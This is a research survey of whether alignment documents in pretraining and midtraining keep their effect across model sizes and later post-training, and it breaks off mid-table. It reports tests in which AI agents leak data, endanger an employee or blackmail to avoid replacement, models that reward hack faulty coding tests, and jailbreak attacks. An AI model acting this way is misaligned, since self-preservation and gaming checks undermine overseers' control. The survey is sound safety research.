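A developer with only the 4B model would have concluded that the documents don't work. That model could apply the charter's rules but hadn't learned the motive from the documents. When its fine-tuning examples consistently favoured the charter over the cheapest crew, it chose the charter's crew 94% to 96% of the time, whatever its midtraining.

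The 4B model showed a faint sign of an effect in another test. When the researchers replaced 2% of the ambiguous examples with ones that favoured the charter, the model with 50 million tokens of charter documents followed the charter 26% of the time, compared with 11% for its control. At the two lower doses, the difference was at most 2 points. This is one run, and Baines and colleagues describe the 4B model as unaffected at every dose, but the result suggests that a proxy run needs a test sensitive enough to detect a weak tendency.

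Adding the 12B model makes the forecast too high instead of too low. At 50 million tokens, uplift rose from 3 points at 4B to 43 at 12B. A straight line through those two results, plotted against the logarithm of model size, predicts 73 points at 27B, but the measured uplift was 36. A minimum size followed by a plateau fits these three models better than steady growth does. A capacity threshold is one possible reason.

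#### Extrapolating from the 12B model

The 12B results can also serve as a forecast for higher doses. A least-squares fit to its four uplifts gives

U = −5.2 + 27.7 log₁₀(d)

where d is the dose in millions of tokens. Each tenfold increase in dose adds about 28 points. At 190 million tokens, the formula gives −5.2 + 27.7 × 2.28, or about 58 points, if model size makes no difference. The measured uplift was 32 points for the 27B model and 53 for GLM.

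The forecast gain of 58 points for the 27B model is wrong, and it is also impossible because the model's control already followed the charter 43% of the time, so the total would be 101%. One remedy is to fit the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of charter choices. Forecasts made this way can't exceed 100%. The table compares several ways to forecast the result at 190 million tokens from the 12B model.

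| Method | Forecast for 27B | Measured | Forecast for GLM | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the uplifts | 58 | 32 | 58 | 53 |
| Same, using the average control at each size | 56 | 40 | 56 | 53 |
| Line through the log-odds | 48 | 32 | 52 | 53 |
| Line through the gap between charter and profit documents | 68 | 63 | 68 | 85 |
| No change from the 12B model at 50 million tokens | 43 | 32 | 43 | 53 |

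The log-odds forecast is almost exact for GLM and 16 points too high for the 27B model. The forecast based on the gap between the two kinds of documents, which doesn't use the controls, is close for the 27B model and 17 points too low for GLM. With five methods and two targets, one method was likely to look good by chance, so these results give little reason to prefer either method. A forecast of no change missed by about 10 points for both models.

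Using a larger proxy model didn't improve the forecast either. A line through the 27B model's own uplifts predicts an uplift of 36 points for GLM at 190 million tokens, which is 17 points below the actual uplift.

The Gemma models would also have been a poor guide to how much data GLM needed. Their charter-following was still rising at the highest doses, so a developer might reasonably have planned for several hundred million tokens. But GLM reached 84% with 20 million tokens under the earlier recipe, and going from 190 million to 1 billion made no difference. The company preference that Graf and colleagues studied levelled off similarly.

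### How much of this is noise?

Each cell of the grid comes from a single training run. The controls suggest how much results can vary between runs. The four 27B controls trained on different amounts of ordinary text and no charter documents. They followed the charter 40%, 32%, 26% and 43% of the time, and these rates don't rise or fall steadily with the amount of text.

The standard deviation of those four rates is about 8 points. Testing a model on 3,000 decisions adds an error of only about 1 point, so most of the variation must come from training. If the charter versions vary as much as the controls, a single uplift at 27B has a standard deviation of about 11 points. The forecast from the 12B line missed by 26 points, more than twice that, so it was probably too high even allowing for noise. The drop in uplift from 36 points at 50 million tokens to 32 at 190 million could easily be noise.

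Another pair of runs supports the same conclusion. Baines and colleagues trained a second 27B model on a corpus without worked cases for two of the charter's rules, neither of which determines the answers in this test. Its rate was 64%, compared with 75% for the original. The same change to GLM's corpus moved its rate by only 1 point. The second 27B run also processed its batches slightly differently, but that seems unlikely to explain the 11-point difference.

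Noise on this scale makes it hard to tell whether a fixed dose of alignment data has the same effect on every model or the dose must grow in proportion to model size. In the first case, the 12B line predicts an uplift of 42 points for the 27B model at 50 million tokens. In the second, 50 million tokens should affect the 27B model as much as about 22 million affect the 12B model, which gives a predicted uplift of 32 points. The measured uplift was 36 points, between the two predictions.

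GLM is a clearer test because it is much larger. At 190 million tokens, the predicted uplift is 58 points for a fixed dose and 31 for a proportional one. The measured uplift was 53, which favours a fixed dose, provided GLM would otherwise respond like a larger Gemma.

### The largest model is also a different kind of model

There is reason to doubt that it would, because GLM comes from another developer, was trained on other data, and is a mixture of experts. The researchers also used a different version of the optimiser for it and fine-tuned fewer of its layers. Measured by active parameters, GLM is the same size as the 12B Gemma, and the line for that Gemma came within 5 points of GLM's uplift. That could be a coincidence, and one model isn't enough to tell which way of counting parameters is better.

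Model family can matter a lot even without a large change in size. Baines and colleagues approximately repeated an experiment from *Model Spec Midtraining* on models from six families. The midtraining documents linked a liking for cream cheese to a broader value, either affordability or support for America. The models were then fine-tuned on examples that expressed this liking. The experiment tested whether the documents and fine-tuning together strengthened the broader value by more than the sum of their separate effects.

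For the Nemo model, this extra effect was 0.20 for affordability and 0.01 for America. For Llama, it was −0.04 for affordability and 0.16 for America. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on which value is tested. The 21-point difference in uplift between the 27B Gemma and GLM could therefore easily come from model family, size or both.

### A fixed dose and a proportional dose

In a second grid, the researchers directly compared the two ways of choosing a dose. They invented a programming language called Python 4, which differs from real Python in eight tested rules, and midtrained three models (Gemma 4 with 12 billion parameters, Gemma 4 with 31 billion, and GLM-4.5-Air) on documents about it. One version of each model got 40 million tokens of these documents, and another got a dose proportional to the model's size.

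The table shows how often, on average, the models followed the eight rules when a problem called for them. The measurement comes after general instruction training but before any fine-tuning on Python 4 code. The controls scored below 1%, so noise between them is not a problem here.

| Model | 40 million tokens | Proportional dose |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 28% | 32% (22 million) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 42% | 49% (56 million) |
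| GLM-4.5-Air | 45% | 75% (200 million) |

A fixed amount of alignment data didn't become less effective as models grew. Within one family, the rate rose by 14 points from 12B to 31B. This is consistent with the idea that a larger model needs no more documents than a small one to learn the same thing. But GLM gained 30 points from five times as much text, while the 12B model did slightly worse with 40 million tokens than with 22 million. An amount that is enough for a small model may leave a large one well short of what it could learn.

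The two Gemma models' rates predicted GLM's rate more accurately with proportional doses than with the fixed dose. With proportional doses, a line through the Gemma rates against the logarithm of model size predicts 72% for GLM, close to the measured 75%. With the fixed dose, the same method predicts 60%, but the measured rate was 45%. Each line is based on only two points, so the accurate forecast may be partly luck.

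Even the accurate average hides large differences between rules:

| Rule, with proportional doses | 12B | 31B | GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| End every line with two semicolons | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Use a negative index to drop an item from a list | 0% | 41% | 93% |
| Write AND and OR in capitals | 11% | 38% | 65% |
| Multiply nested lists with @ | 94% | 98% | 84% |
| Group the digits of large numbers | 86% | 61% | 57% |

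Nothing in the 31B model's results suggested that GLM would adopt the semicolons, but the 12B model grouped the digits of large numbers more reliably than either larger model. Real Python already allows an @ operator and grouped digits, which may be why the 12B model learned those two rules so easily. Developers who want to forecast how well a model will follow a specification should probably track each rule separately, since average compliance can improve as predicted while compliance with a particular rule stays at zero.

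### Settings tuned at one size

*Inoculation midtraining* uses documents to influence which traits a model picks up from later training. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tests it on three sizes of model from NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 family, whereas the shipping experiment changed model family as well as size. The researchers chose the amount and types of documents by experimenting on the 120B model, then used the same setup for the other two.

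The size of the effect did not carry over reliably from one model size to another, and neither did the comparison between document types. Adding alignment data to pretraining worked at 120B parameters but not consistently at 30B. At 550B, misaligned behaviour fell significantly in situations unlike the later training examples, but not notably in situations like them. Documents focused on safe behaviour did about as well as those focused on unsafe behaviour at 550B, but not at 120B.

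The paper suggests that model scale is not the most important factor, since the 120B model did better than both the 30B and 550B models. That may be right, but the settings were chosen only for the 120B model, and the other two might have done as well or better with separate tuning. The results still fairly represent what happens when a developer optimises a recipe on one model and copies it to another without further tests.

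### Safety reflections from 135M to 4B

The studies above all add data in midtraining. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Safe Data*, change the whole pretraining corpus and compare four model sizes. They split each document into segments of up to about 100 words and insert a label from a small classifier after each one, either "safe" or "unsafe" with a category of harm. After an unsafe segment, they also insert the token that marks the end of a text, so that the model learns to stop generating.

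Unlike the labels that Maini and colleagues scattered at random through harmful passages, each reflection is an assessment of the text just before it and requires no special search procedure when the model generates an answer. The researchers add the same reflections to the answers used in post-training.

Their main models have 1.7 billion parameters and were trained on 100 billion tokens. The table shows how often these models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the opening of a harmful answer and the model continues it. In the second, an algorithm searches for a string of text that makes the model comply.

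| Where the reflections appear | Prewritten opening | Optimised string |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 64% | 36% |
| Pretraining only | 65% | 60% |
| Post-training only | 18% | 7% |
| Both | 7% | 2% |

Most of the improvement comes from post-training. Pretraining adds about 10 points for the first attack and 6 for the second, based on the difference between the last two rows, which is the fair comparison. General ability hardly changed, averaging 46.8% on six tests with reflections and 47.6% without.

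Li and colleagues then repeated the comparison with models of 135 million, 360 million and 4 billion parameters. The version with reflections in both stages resisted attacks best at every size. On this measure, testing even a very small proxy would have identified the right option, whereas testing the 4B model in the shipping task would not have. One possible reason is that judging a short passage is simpler than inferring a motive from documents and acting on it.

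The comparison changed more with size when the task was to classify text as safe or unsafe. At 1.7 billion parameters, the model with reflections in both stages caught 91% of unsafe responses, compared with 80% for the model with reflections only in post-training, but it was also slightly more likely to flag safe responses as unsafe. Larger models learned much more from post-training alone, so the gap narrowed but did not close. Uplift can shrink even while the safety-pretrained model keeps improving, because the control improves faster. In that case, a forecast from the smallest models would overestimate the uplift in larger ones.

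The researchers suggest that larger models might need reflections only in a later part of pretraining, which would make the data cheaper to prepare. They didn't test this. The idea seems more plausible for harmful requests than for broader values, given what Minder and colleagues found about late reflections.

#### Fewer reflections

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues varied the spacing of the reflections in 360M models trained on 25 billion tokens. Under the attack with a prewritten opening, the model complied with 21% of harmful requests when segments were up to 100 words long, 27% at 200 words, 39% at 300 and 33% at 1,000. Under the optimised string, the compliance rate rose from 1% at 100 words to between 22% and 31% at the wider spacings.

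The amount of alignment data looks like it has a strong effect, but post-training used the same spacing between reflections as pretraining. A model with wider spacing therefore had fewer examples to learn from and fewer chances to stop itself while writing an answer. The experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also can't show whether a 4B model would need fewer reflections than a 360M one, because the spacing varied at only one model size.

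### A scaling law fitted to simulated data

An anonymous manuscript, *Scaling Laws for Alignment Pretraining*, proposes the kind of formula that these experiments lack, but tests it only on simulated data, without training any models. It adapts the loss formula of Hoffmann and colleagues, replacing total training tokens with alignment tokens, and reports an almost perfect fit for model sizes from 125 million to 70 billion parameters. The simulation generated the data from the same formula with some noise added, so the close fit is not evidence about real alignment data.

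The simulation varied model size at a single dose of alignment data, and dose at a single model size. The fitted coefficient for model size was off by 42%, even though the formula was correct by construction, because size made little difference at the dose chosen for that test. A real grid would need several sizes at several doses, including doses where size has a visible effect.

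## Does the effect survive post-training, and does scale change that?

The effect of alignment data in pretraining sometimes survives post-training and sometimes disappears. Studies have found both outcomes in models from about 7 billion to 110 billion parameters, and nobody has shown that either becomes more likely as models grow. The content of post-training seems to matter more than model size.

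### Why light post-training misleads

Researchers usually give their models only a little post-training. In the shipping experiments, Baines and colleagues used 100 million tokens of general instructions and left out reasoning training. Tice and colleagues used about 4 billion tokens of conversations and then 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Commercial developers do much more post-training, and a growing part of it is reinforcement learning. A developer who compares a small research model with a deployed one therefore changes both N and T in the uplift formula, and can easily mistake the effect of heavier post-training for an effect of size.

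Uplift can shrink during post-training because the model forgets the alignment data or because the control catches up. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the uplift from aligned documents throughout training fell from 35.5 points before post-training to 21.7 points after it, measured without a system prompt. Of the 13.8 points lost, 9.8 came from the control improving and 4.0 from the treated model getting worse. If the control is catching up, better post-training may make the documents unnecessary, but if the model is forgetting them, the developer may need to repeat them.

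### Where the effect lasted

With a system prompt describing a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant, Tice and colleagues' control model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on aligned documents throughout. The gap was 22 to 29 percentage points across the four prompt settings. It lasted through training on another 728 million tokens of Python exercises and multiple-choice questions, none of which favoured misaligned behaviour.

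Their post-training left plenty of room for the documents to help, because its safety examples mostly taught the model to handle toxic or dangerous requests, while the test is about deception and power-seeking. The researchers also tested OLMo 3 7B, a released model whose developers had used the full version of the same post-training recipe, including reinforcement learning. Without a system prompt, it chose the misaligned action 15% of the time, compared with 13% for the model trained on aligned documents. OLMo 3 also had different pretraining and much higher general ability, so post-training may not explain its low rate. Still, on this test the documents could improve a model like OLMo 3 by at most 15 percentage points.

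*Model Spec Midtraining* gives stronger evidence because its test looks less like its training data. Li and colleagues trained two 32-billion-parameter models on documents explaining a specification, then fine-tuned them on short conversations consistent with it. In the test, the model works as a company's email agent, finds out it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or putting an employee in danger. The table shows how often the models took a harmful action.

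| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor alignment fine-tuning | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

These are averages over four training runs. When Baines and colleagues retested the released models, they got 3% and 11% for the last row, so the main result holds up.

The benefit depends on how much fine-tuning follows. Li and colleagues kept the documents at 41 million tokens and varied the fine-tuning data from 1,250 to 80,000 examples. On Qwen3, models trained on the documents needed only about a tenth as many fine-tuning examples with reasoning to reach the same result. A developer with only a few thousand good examples would therefore gain a lot from the documents. But at the largest amounts of fine-tuning data, models with and without the documents both came close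 to zero harmful actions, though a harder test might still show a difference. Li and colleagues also warn that the method might not scale to heavy reasoning post-training.

The most direct evidence on reinforcement learning comes from Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic trained models on documents about its constitution for Claude models and on stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of both reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional scenario from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

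Anthropic then gave the same reinforcement learning to four versions of a smaller Claude model, three of them trained on constitution documents. *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the work, reports that the versions that started out better aligned stayed ahead throughout. This is encouraging, but the reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour, so it pushed the models in the same direction as the documents. Two of the three versions trained on the documents also had better fine-tuning data than the baseline, so only the third shows the effect of the documents alone.

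Kutasov and colleagues also show that good post-training can leave little room for further improvement. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on just 3 million tokens of conversations in which the assistant advises a user on an ethical dilemma. The average rate of misbehaviour on three tests, one of them blackmail, fell from 22% to about 1%. For a developer who already had this data, adding documents could lower that rate by at most about 1 percentage point.

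### Reasoning training and distance from the documents

OpenAI tested the documents from Tice and colleagues on a model about the size of o4-mini, one of its smaller reasoning models. One version trained on 340 million tokens about well-behaved AI, another trained on the same amount about misbehaving AI, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

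After this, the results depended on how closely the test resembled the documents:

- **Multiple-choice questions.** On the test from Tice and colleagues, the version with aligned documents did best and the one with misaligned documents did worst. The gaps were smaller than in the original study.
- **Conversations.** On five of seven tests, the two kinds of document gave similar results. The aligned documents did better on blackmail, and the misaligned ones did better on a test of concern for human well-being.
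- **Tasks with tools.** The three versions did not differ significantly on average. These tests included secretly breaking rules and cheating on impossible coding problems.

OpenAI writes that the effects tend to disappear after reasoning training, but the gap in the multiple-choice results remained, which doesn't fit this well. The study shows more clearly that the effect doesn't extend to unfamiliar situations. If the documents never changed how the model acts when it has tools, reasoning training had nothing to remove. Testing the models on the same tasks before and after reasoning training would help settle this, as long as they could do the tasks before it.

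Baines and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning more directly, using a Gemma 4 model with 26 billion parameters. To get a model that could reason, they added the parameter changes from midtraining to Google's finished assistant. After supervised fine-tuning on ambiguous assignments, the uplift from charter documents was 34 points according to the main text, but 20 according to the full results. After reinforcement learning on the same kind of assignment, without written reasoning, the uplift was only 8 points. Versions that did write out their reasoning sometimes still recalled and quoted the charter, but chose the cheapest crew anyway.

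Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken the effect. In the Python 4 experiments, models midtrained on all eight rules practised only four of them in fine-tuning, and models of every size followed the other four less often afterwards. *Alignment midtraining for animals* reports a similar loss in Llama 3.1 8B. On a test of compassion for animals, the model trained on documents scored 77%, compared with 40% for one trained on question-and-answer pairs. Training on 5,000 unrelated instruction examples removed this advantage, even though the documents had provided about 27 times as many tokens on the subject as the answers had.

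### How 164 examples can undo 190 million tokens

GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 90% of the time after training on 190 million tokens of charter documents and fine-tuning on only ambiguous examples. When Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew, the rate fell to 13%. The model could still recite the charter, and in conversation it endorsed following rules over making a profit about as often as before.

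The table shows whether a larger model or a larger dose gave more protection, with uplift in percentage points.

| Model | Dose | Uplift, no conflicting examples | Charter documents, 2% conflicting | Control, 2% conflicting | Uplift, 2% conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 5 million | 10 | 7% | 8% | −1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 50 million | 43 | 9% | 8% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5 million | 8 | 5% | 4% | 1 |
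| Gemma 3 27B | 190 million | 32 | 5% | 10% | −5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 20 million | 31 | 15% | 4% | 11 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 190 million | 53 | 13% | 5% | 8 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1 billion | unknown | 17% | not run | unknown |

More alignment data gave hardly any extra protection. For the 27B model, 38 times as many tokens added 24 points of uplift when the examples were ambiguous and none when 2% of them conflicted. GLM kept a little of its uplift, though percentage points understate how much because both rates are close to zero. In log-odds, GLM with 190 million tokens kept more than a third of the effect, whereas the 12B model with 50 million kept about 7%.

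GLM also showed the only clear resistance in the reverse experiment. Baines and colleagues midtrained models on documents about maximising profit, then included 164 examples that favoured the charter. With 190 million tokens of profit documents, GLM followed the charter 38% of the time, compared with 77% for its control. The 12B model was no more resistant than its control, and the 27B model was only slightly more resistant. Larger models may retain a midtrained motive better, but the GLM result comes from a single run on a model from a different family.

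The 2% figure also understates the importance of the conflicting data. The other 98% of the examples fit both motives equally well, so only the 164 conflicting examples favoured one over the other. When Baines and colleagues repeated the conflict test from *Model Spec Midtraining*, most of the fine-tuning examples supported the specification. The table shows harmful actions by Qwen2.5-32B.

| Conflicting examples | With documents | Without documents | Uplift |
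|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6% | 44% | 38 points |
| 2% | 31% | 65% | 34 points |

Here, 2% conflicting data did a lot of harm, but the documents helped almost as much as before. With 20% conflicting data, the model with documents took harmful actions 67% of the time, the same rate as the original model without alignment training, but it still did better than a model fine-tuned without the documents. A developer who looked only at the finished model's behaviour, without comparing it with a control, would wrongly conclude that the documents had stopped working.

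*Constitutional Midtraining* (Cho, Tice and colleagues, 2026) also found mixed results. As Baines and colleagues summarise it, midtraining on constitutional documents helped in several settings, but helped less when models had to resist active pressure or conflict after supervised fine-tuning.

### Can documents control what a model learns later?

A developer might hope that alignment data will limit the damage when later training goes wrong. Jose and Stastny (2026) tested this in *Shallow Beliefs* using reward hacking, where a model gets a high reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Models that learn to do this on coding problems can also become more willing to deceive or harm people in unrelated situations, which is called emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model associates cheating with being a bad AI. Telling the model in its training prompts that cheating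 is acceptable can prevent emergent misalignment.

Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents (200 million tokens) that all described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. They then gave it reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests. Before the reinforcement learning, the model seemed to have accepted the documents' message. It defended reward hacking in debate and approved of examples of its own cheating.

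The documents nevertheless seem to have made the outcome worse. The four models that were trained on the documents and learned to cheat had misalignment scores between 0.37 and 0.55, on a scale from 0 to 1. The five trained without the documents scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Telling the model in the prompt that cheating was acceptable still worked.

The models with documents usually started cheating sooner, so they were rewarded for it during more of the short training run, which may explain part of the difference. They were also somewhat more misaligned on one test before reinforcement learning began, but leaving out that test did not change the main result.

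After training on documents that linked reward hacking to particular ethical views, models that later learned to reward hack also adopted those views. Jose and Stastny conclude that documents can create a new association but do not easily override an old one, such as the link between reward hacking and misalignment.

New associations may be easier to teach than old ones are to change, which could explain some of the successes. The link between cream cheese and affordability in *Model Spec Midtraining* was new, and so was the shipping charter. The association between AI and power-seeking is old, but Tice and colleagues still reduced power-seeking choices with aligned documents. They used more than 25 times as much text as Jose and Stastny and mixed it in throughout pretraining, which may have made the association easier to change. However, they report that their aligned documents did not prevent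 emergent misalignment.

### Why do documents about misbehaving AI sometimes help?

Tice and colleagues found that the model trained on misaligned documents throughout was less misaligned after post-training than the control, at 21% compared with 34% with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt. In OpenAI's conversation tests, models trained on either kind of document did at least as well as those trained on neither. OpenAI suggests that the documents may mainly make alignment failures easier for the model to recognise, so that it learns better behaviour faster in later training. The 4chan experiments showed a similar effect for toxic text.

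We can roughly check this explanation by splitting the uplift into two parts. Let s be the benefit that both kinds of document share, and c the part that depends on whether the AI in them behaves well. The uplift is s + c for aligned documents and s − c for misaligned ones. The table shows this split for Tice and colleagues' results after post-training, where the control chose the misaligned action 33.5% of the time.

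| Position of documents | Aligned documents | Misaligned documents | Shared part (s) | Part from the AI's behaviour (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 9.3% | 20.9% | 18.4 points | 5.8 points |
| Midtraining only | 13.8% | 42.3% | 5.5 | 14.3 |
| Final stage only | 9.4% | 42.6% | 7.5 | 16.6 |

If good and bad examples have equal and opposite effects, any text about AI systems in these dilemmas would have produced three quarters of the uplift from documents spread throughout training, so salience is a reasonable explanation there. Salience can't explain the effect of documents added late in training, because the misaligned ones made the model worse than the control. The exact figures are unreliable because they depend on that assumption and on one run per condition.

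The part of the effect that both midtrained models share may not come from salience either. OpenAI's control model skipped midtraining, so the other two trained on 340 million more tokens. OpenAI also says the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests. A useful comparison would be a model midtrained on documents that describe the same dilemmas but stop before the AI makes a choice.

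The forecast depends on why the documents help. If they help mostly by making the model familiar with AI as a subject, a larger model may need them less, because its ordinary training data already contains more discussion of AI. If they help by showing good behaviour, more ordinary text wouldn't replace them.

### Do larger models revert to pretraining?

A theoretical argument also suggests that pretraining has lasting effects. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) argues that models are "elastic", meaning that the larger an earlier dataset was, the less further training changes the model's fit to it. Pretraining datasets are far larger than alignment fine-tuning datasets, so the model first loses what it learned in fine-tuning and moves back towards its pretraining behaviour. In the paper's experiments, this tendency was stronger in larger models and in models pretrained on more data.

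That seems to favour putting alignment data in pretraining, but the theory doesn't clearly predict what happens to a small set of documents there. They should last if they count as part of the whole pretraining corpus, but fade quickly if they count as a separate dataset, which can be much smaller than the fine-tuning data. For example, Tice and colleagues added 500 million alignment tokens in the final stage, an eighth of the 4 billion tokens in their supervised fine-tuning.

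Tice and colleagues didn't find this kind of reversion when they trained their models further on Python and multiple-choice questions. Models trained with and without alignment documents mostly stayed at the level of misalignment they had after post-training. This was one fairly mild test at one model size, so it doesn't rule out reversion under heavier training.

The results of Baines and colleagues fit poorly with the idea that document training is especially durable, since larger doses didn't protect the Gemma models from 164 conflicting examples. But the results don't disprove elasticity, because those examples taught a specific alternative and even 190 million tokens is tiny compared with the models' original pretraining. Without charter documents, the models generally preferred the cheapest crew, so reverting to pretraining behaviour would also mean abandoning the charter. In that case,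 stronger elasticity in larger models would make midtraining less durable as models grow, although GLM's slightly better resistance points the other way.

The evidence that elasticity grows with size is also incomplete. *Language Models Resist Alignment* reports the direction of the trend but leaves a quantitative analysis of model size to future work. Without knowing the rate of increase, a developer can't calculate how much of an effect measured at 7 billion parameters will remain at 70 billion.

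### What could explain the split?

The results fall into a clearer order when we compare what the later training rewarded.

| Study | Model size | Later training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (*Model Spec Midtraining*) | 32B | Examples that follow the specification | 7 to 43 points better than fine-tuning with reasoning alone |
| Kutasov and colleagues | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning for harmlessness | Lead maintained |
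| Tice and colleagues | 6.9B | General instructions with some safety examples | 24 points better with the "helpful, honest, and harmless" prompt |
| OpenAI | Not disclosed | Reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks | Gap on multiple-choice questions, none on average with tools |
| *Alignment midtraining for animals* | 8B | Unrelated instructions | Advantage over question-and-answer training lost |
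| Baines and colleagues | 12B to 110B | Ambiguous examples, 2% of them conflicting | Between 5 points worse and 11 points better |
| Jose and Stastny | 70B | Reinforcement learning that rewards cheating | More misaligned than without documents |

Alignment data worked best when later training supported the same lesson, had mixed results when later training was unrelated, and worked worst when later training rewarded the opposite. The type of later training explains more of the differences in results than model size does. This also fits *Model Spec Midtraining*, where the documents and the fine-tuning worked much better together than either alone.

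The similarity between the documents and the test explains part of the remaining difference in results. Tice and colleagues and OpenAI both found an effect on the same multiple-choice questions, even though OpenAI's post-training was very different. OpenAI lost the effect only on tests less similar to the documents. Kutasov and colleagues improved behaviour in situations unlike their documents, but they used different documents and then trained for harmlessness. We can't tell which of these two changes caused the improvement.

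Timing may also matter. Among these studies, only Tice and colleagues added documents throughout pretraining, which had a more durable effect than adding them only in midtraining. The failures at OpenAI, in the shipping task, and in *Shallow Beliefs* all involved documents added after the main pretraining run. Jose and Stastny added theirs to a model that had already been post-trained, so their result may not apply to documents used earlier.

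None of this establishes a trend with model size. Only the shipping experiments vary size widely while keeping the later training nearly the same, and their 27-billion and 110-billion-parameter models come from different families. Kutasov and colleagues report improvements in every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but say they have no systematic evidence on how the methods scale. Those models also had other changes to their safety training.

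For now, a developer would learn more by varying the post-training of one proxy model than by building proxies of several sizes with the same light post-training. This would also take less compute. Tice and colleagues used less than 1% as many tokens for supervised fine-tuning as for pretraining, so ten versions of that fine-tuning would take less than a tenth of the compute of a new pretraining run. Reinforcement learning would require more compute, because the model has to generate its own answers. At least one version should include a small share of examples that conflict with the alignment documents, since real post-training data probably contains some.

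## Which measurements on small models can be extrapolated?

Loss on held-out text extrapolates best from small models, and answers to fixed-choice questions extrapolate less reliably. Behaviour in long tasks with tools is the hardest to forecast, because small models often can't do the tasks at all. This is a problem because developers add alignment data to change behaviour.

### Loss on held-out text

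Loss is an average over every token in a large body of text, and even tiny models predict some of those tokens better as they grow. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a loss law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and used it to accurately predict the loss of a model with 268 million.

Finding the scaling law took a lot of tuning. Models of each size were trained with randomly chosen settings, and only the best result for each size was kept. With 4 settings per size no law was visible, with 64 there was a rough one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models are more sensitive to their training settings: 7.9% of the settings came close to the best loss at 4M parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134M.

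Poor tuning can also reverse a comparison between datasets. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* used 125M-parameter models to compare a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Slightly raising the learning rate changed which version gave the lower loss and the better benchmark scores. A developer can check for this by repeating the comparison between the alignment data and its control at two or three learning rates.

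Even a well-tuned scaling law is unreliable far from the data it was fitted to. When Lourie, Cho and colleagues fitted the same law to separate samples of runs, the curves agreed near the tested sizes but diverged at larger ones. They diverged mainly because small models barely constrain E, the loss that remains however large the model gets.

The bigger problem for alignment data is that loss is a proxy for ability only while the training data stays the same. Models trained on one corpus to the same loss tend to have similar abilities, even if their architectures differ. This relationship fails when the data changes, which the researchers call perhaps the most important limitation of small-scale experiments. Adding alignment documents changes the data, so the loss-based mixture laws can't replace testing behaviour directly.

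### Do data changes shift the curve or alter its slope?

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, found that better data both shifts the loss curve and changes its slope. They trained over 2,000 models, from 100 million to 8 billion parameters, on 23 datasets made from web pages. Fourteen were filtered versions, and nine contained text rewritten by a language model. If better data only shifted the curve, an advantage in a small run would be a fair guide to the advantage in a large one, but because the slope also changes, the advantage can grow, shrink or reverse.

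Changing the data affected the coefficients A and B, the exponents α and β, and E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. Across five filtered versions of the data, α ranged from 0.26 to 0.44. Making a model ten times larger reduces the loss from limited model size to 55% of its original value when α is 0.26, and to 36% when α is 0.44. Many of the fitted curves crossed, so the best dataset depended on the compute available. The best share of synthetic text also changed with compute.

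It is less certain how often this happens in practice. Training an 8B model on 200 billion tokens, the top of both ranges, takes about 10^22 operations. Ardalani and colleagues extend their curves to the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost 4,000 times as much compute, and over that distance a small error in an exponent can cause a large error in the prediction. They also found that datasets with higher exponents had larger coefficients, which they describe as a trade-off. Some of this is probably arithmetic, because A is the size of its term for a model with one parameter, and a steeper line through the same measurements has to start higher.

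Magnusson and colleagues also saw curves cross frequently, but couldn't easily separate real crossings from noise. Even so, they ranked about 80% of pairs correctly using small models. Crossings may matter more over longer extrapolations than theirs.

None of the 23 datasets contained alignment data. One filter did remove offensive pages, but the researchers measured only its effect on loss.

### Does the gain widen, hold or narrow?

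Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, offer a simple way to test this. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three corpora, with 10^18 to 10^20 operations per model. If two errors each follow a power law in compute F, so does their ratio:

G(F) = treatment error / baseline error = γ F^Δβ

Here γ sets the starting ratio, and Δβ is the baseline's rate of improvement minus the treatment's. On logarithmic axes, the ratio follows a straight line with slope Δβ. Most of the comparisons were between two kinds of test text on the same models, such as Nigerian and US English. Others were between training algorithms on the same text, which is closer to comparing a model given alignment data with its control.

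The sign of the slope, Δβ, is easy to misread. Held and colleagues describe a negative Δβ as a narrowing gap because their treatment usually starts behind the baseline. A model with alignment data should start ahead, with a ratio below 1, so a negative Δβ means its lead is widening.

In this invented example, the control makes the misaligned choice 40% of the time at 10^19 operations and 32% at 10^20. If that trend continues, it will do so about 20% of the time at 10^22. The model with alignment data makes that choice 30% of the time at 10^19, which is 0.75 times the control's rate and an uplift of 10 points. The table shows three possible results for this model at 10^20 and what each implies.

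| Lead | Rate at 10^20 | Ratio at 10^20 | Δβ | Forecast ratio at 10^22 | Forecast uplift at 10^22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Widens | 21.6% | 0.675 | −0.046 | 0.55 | 9 points |
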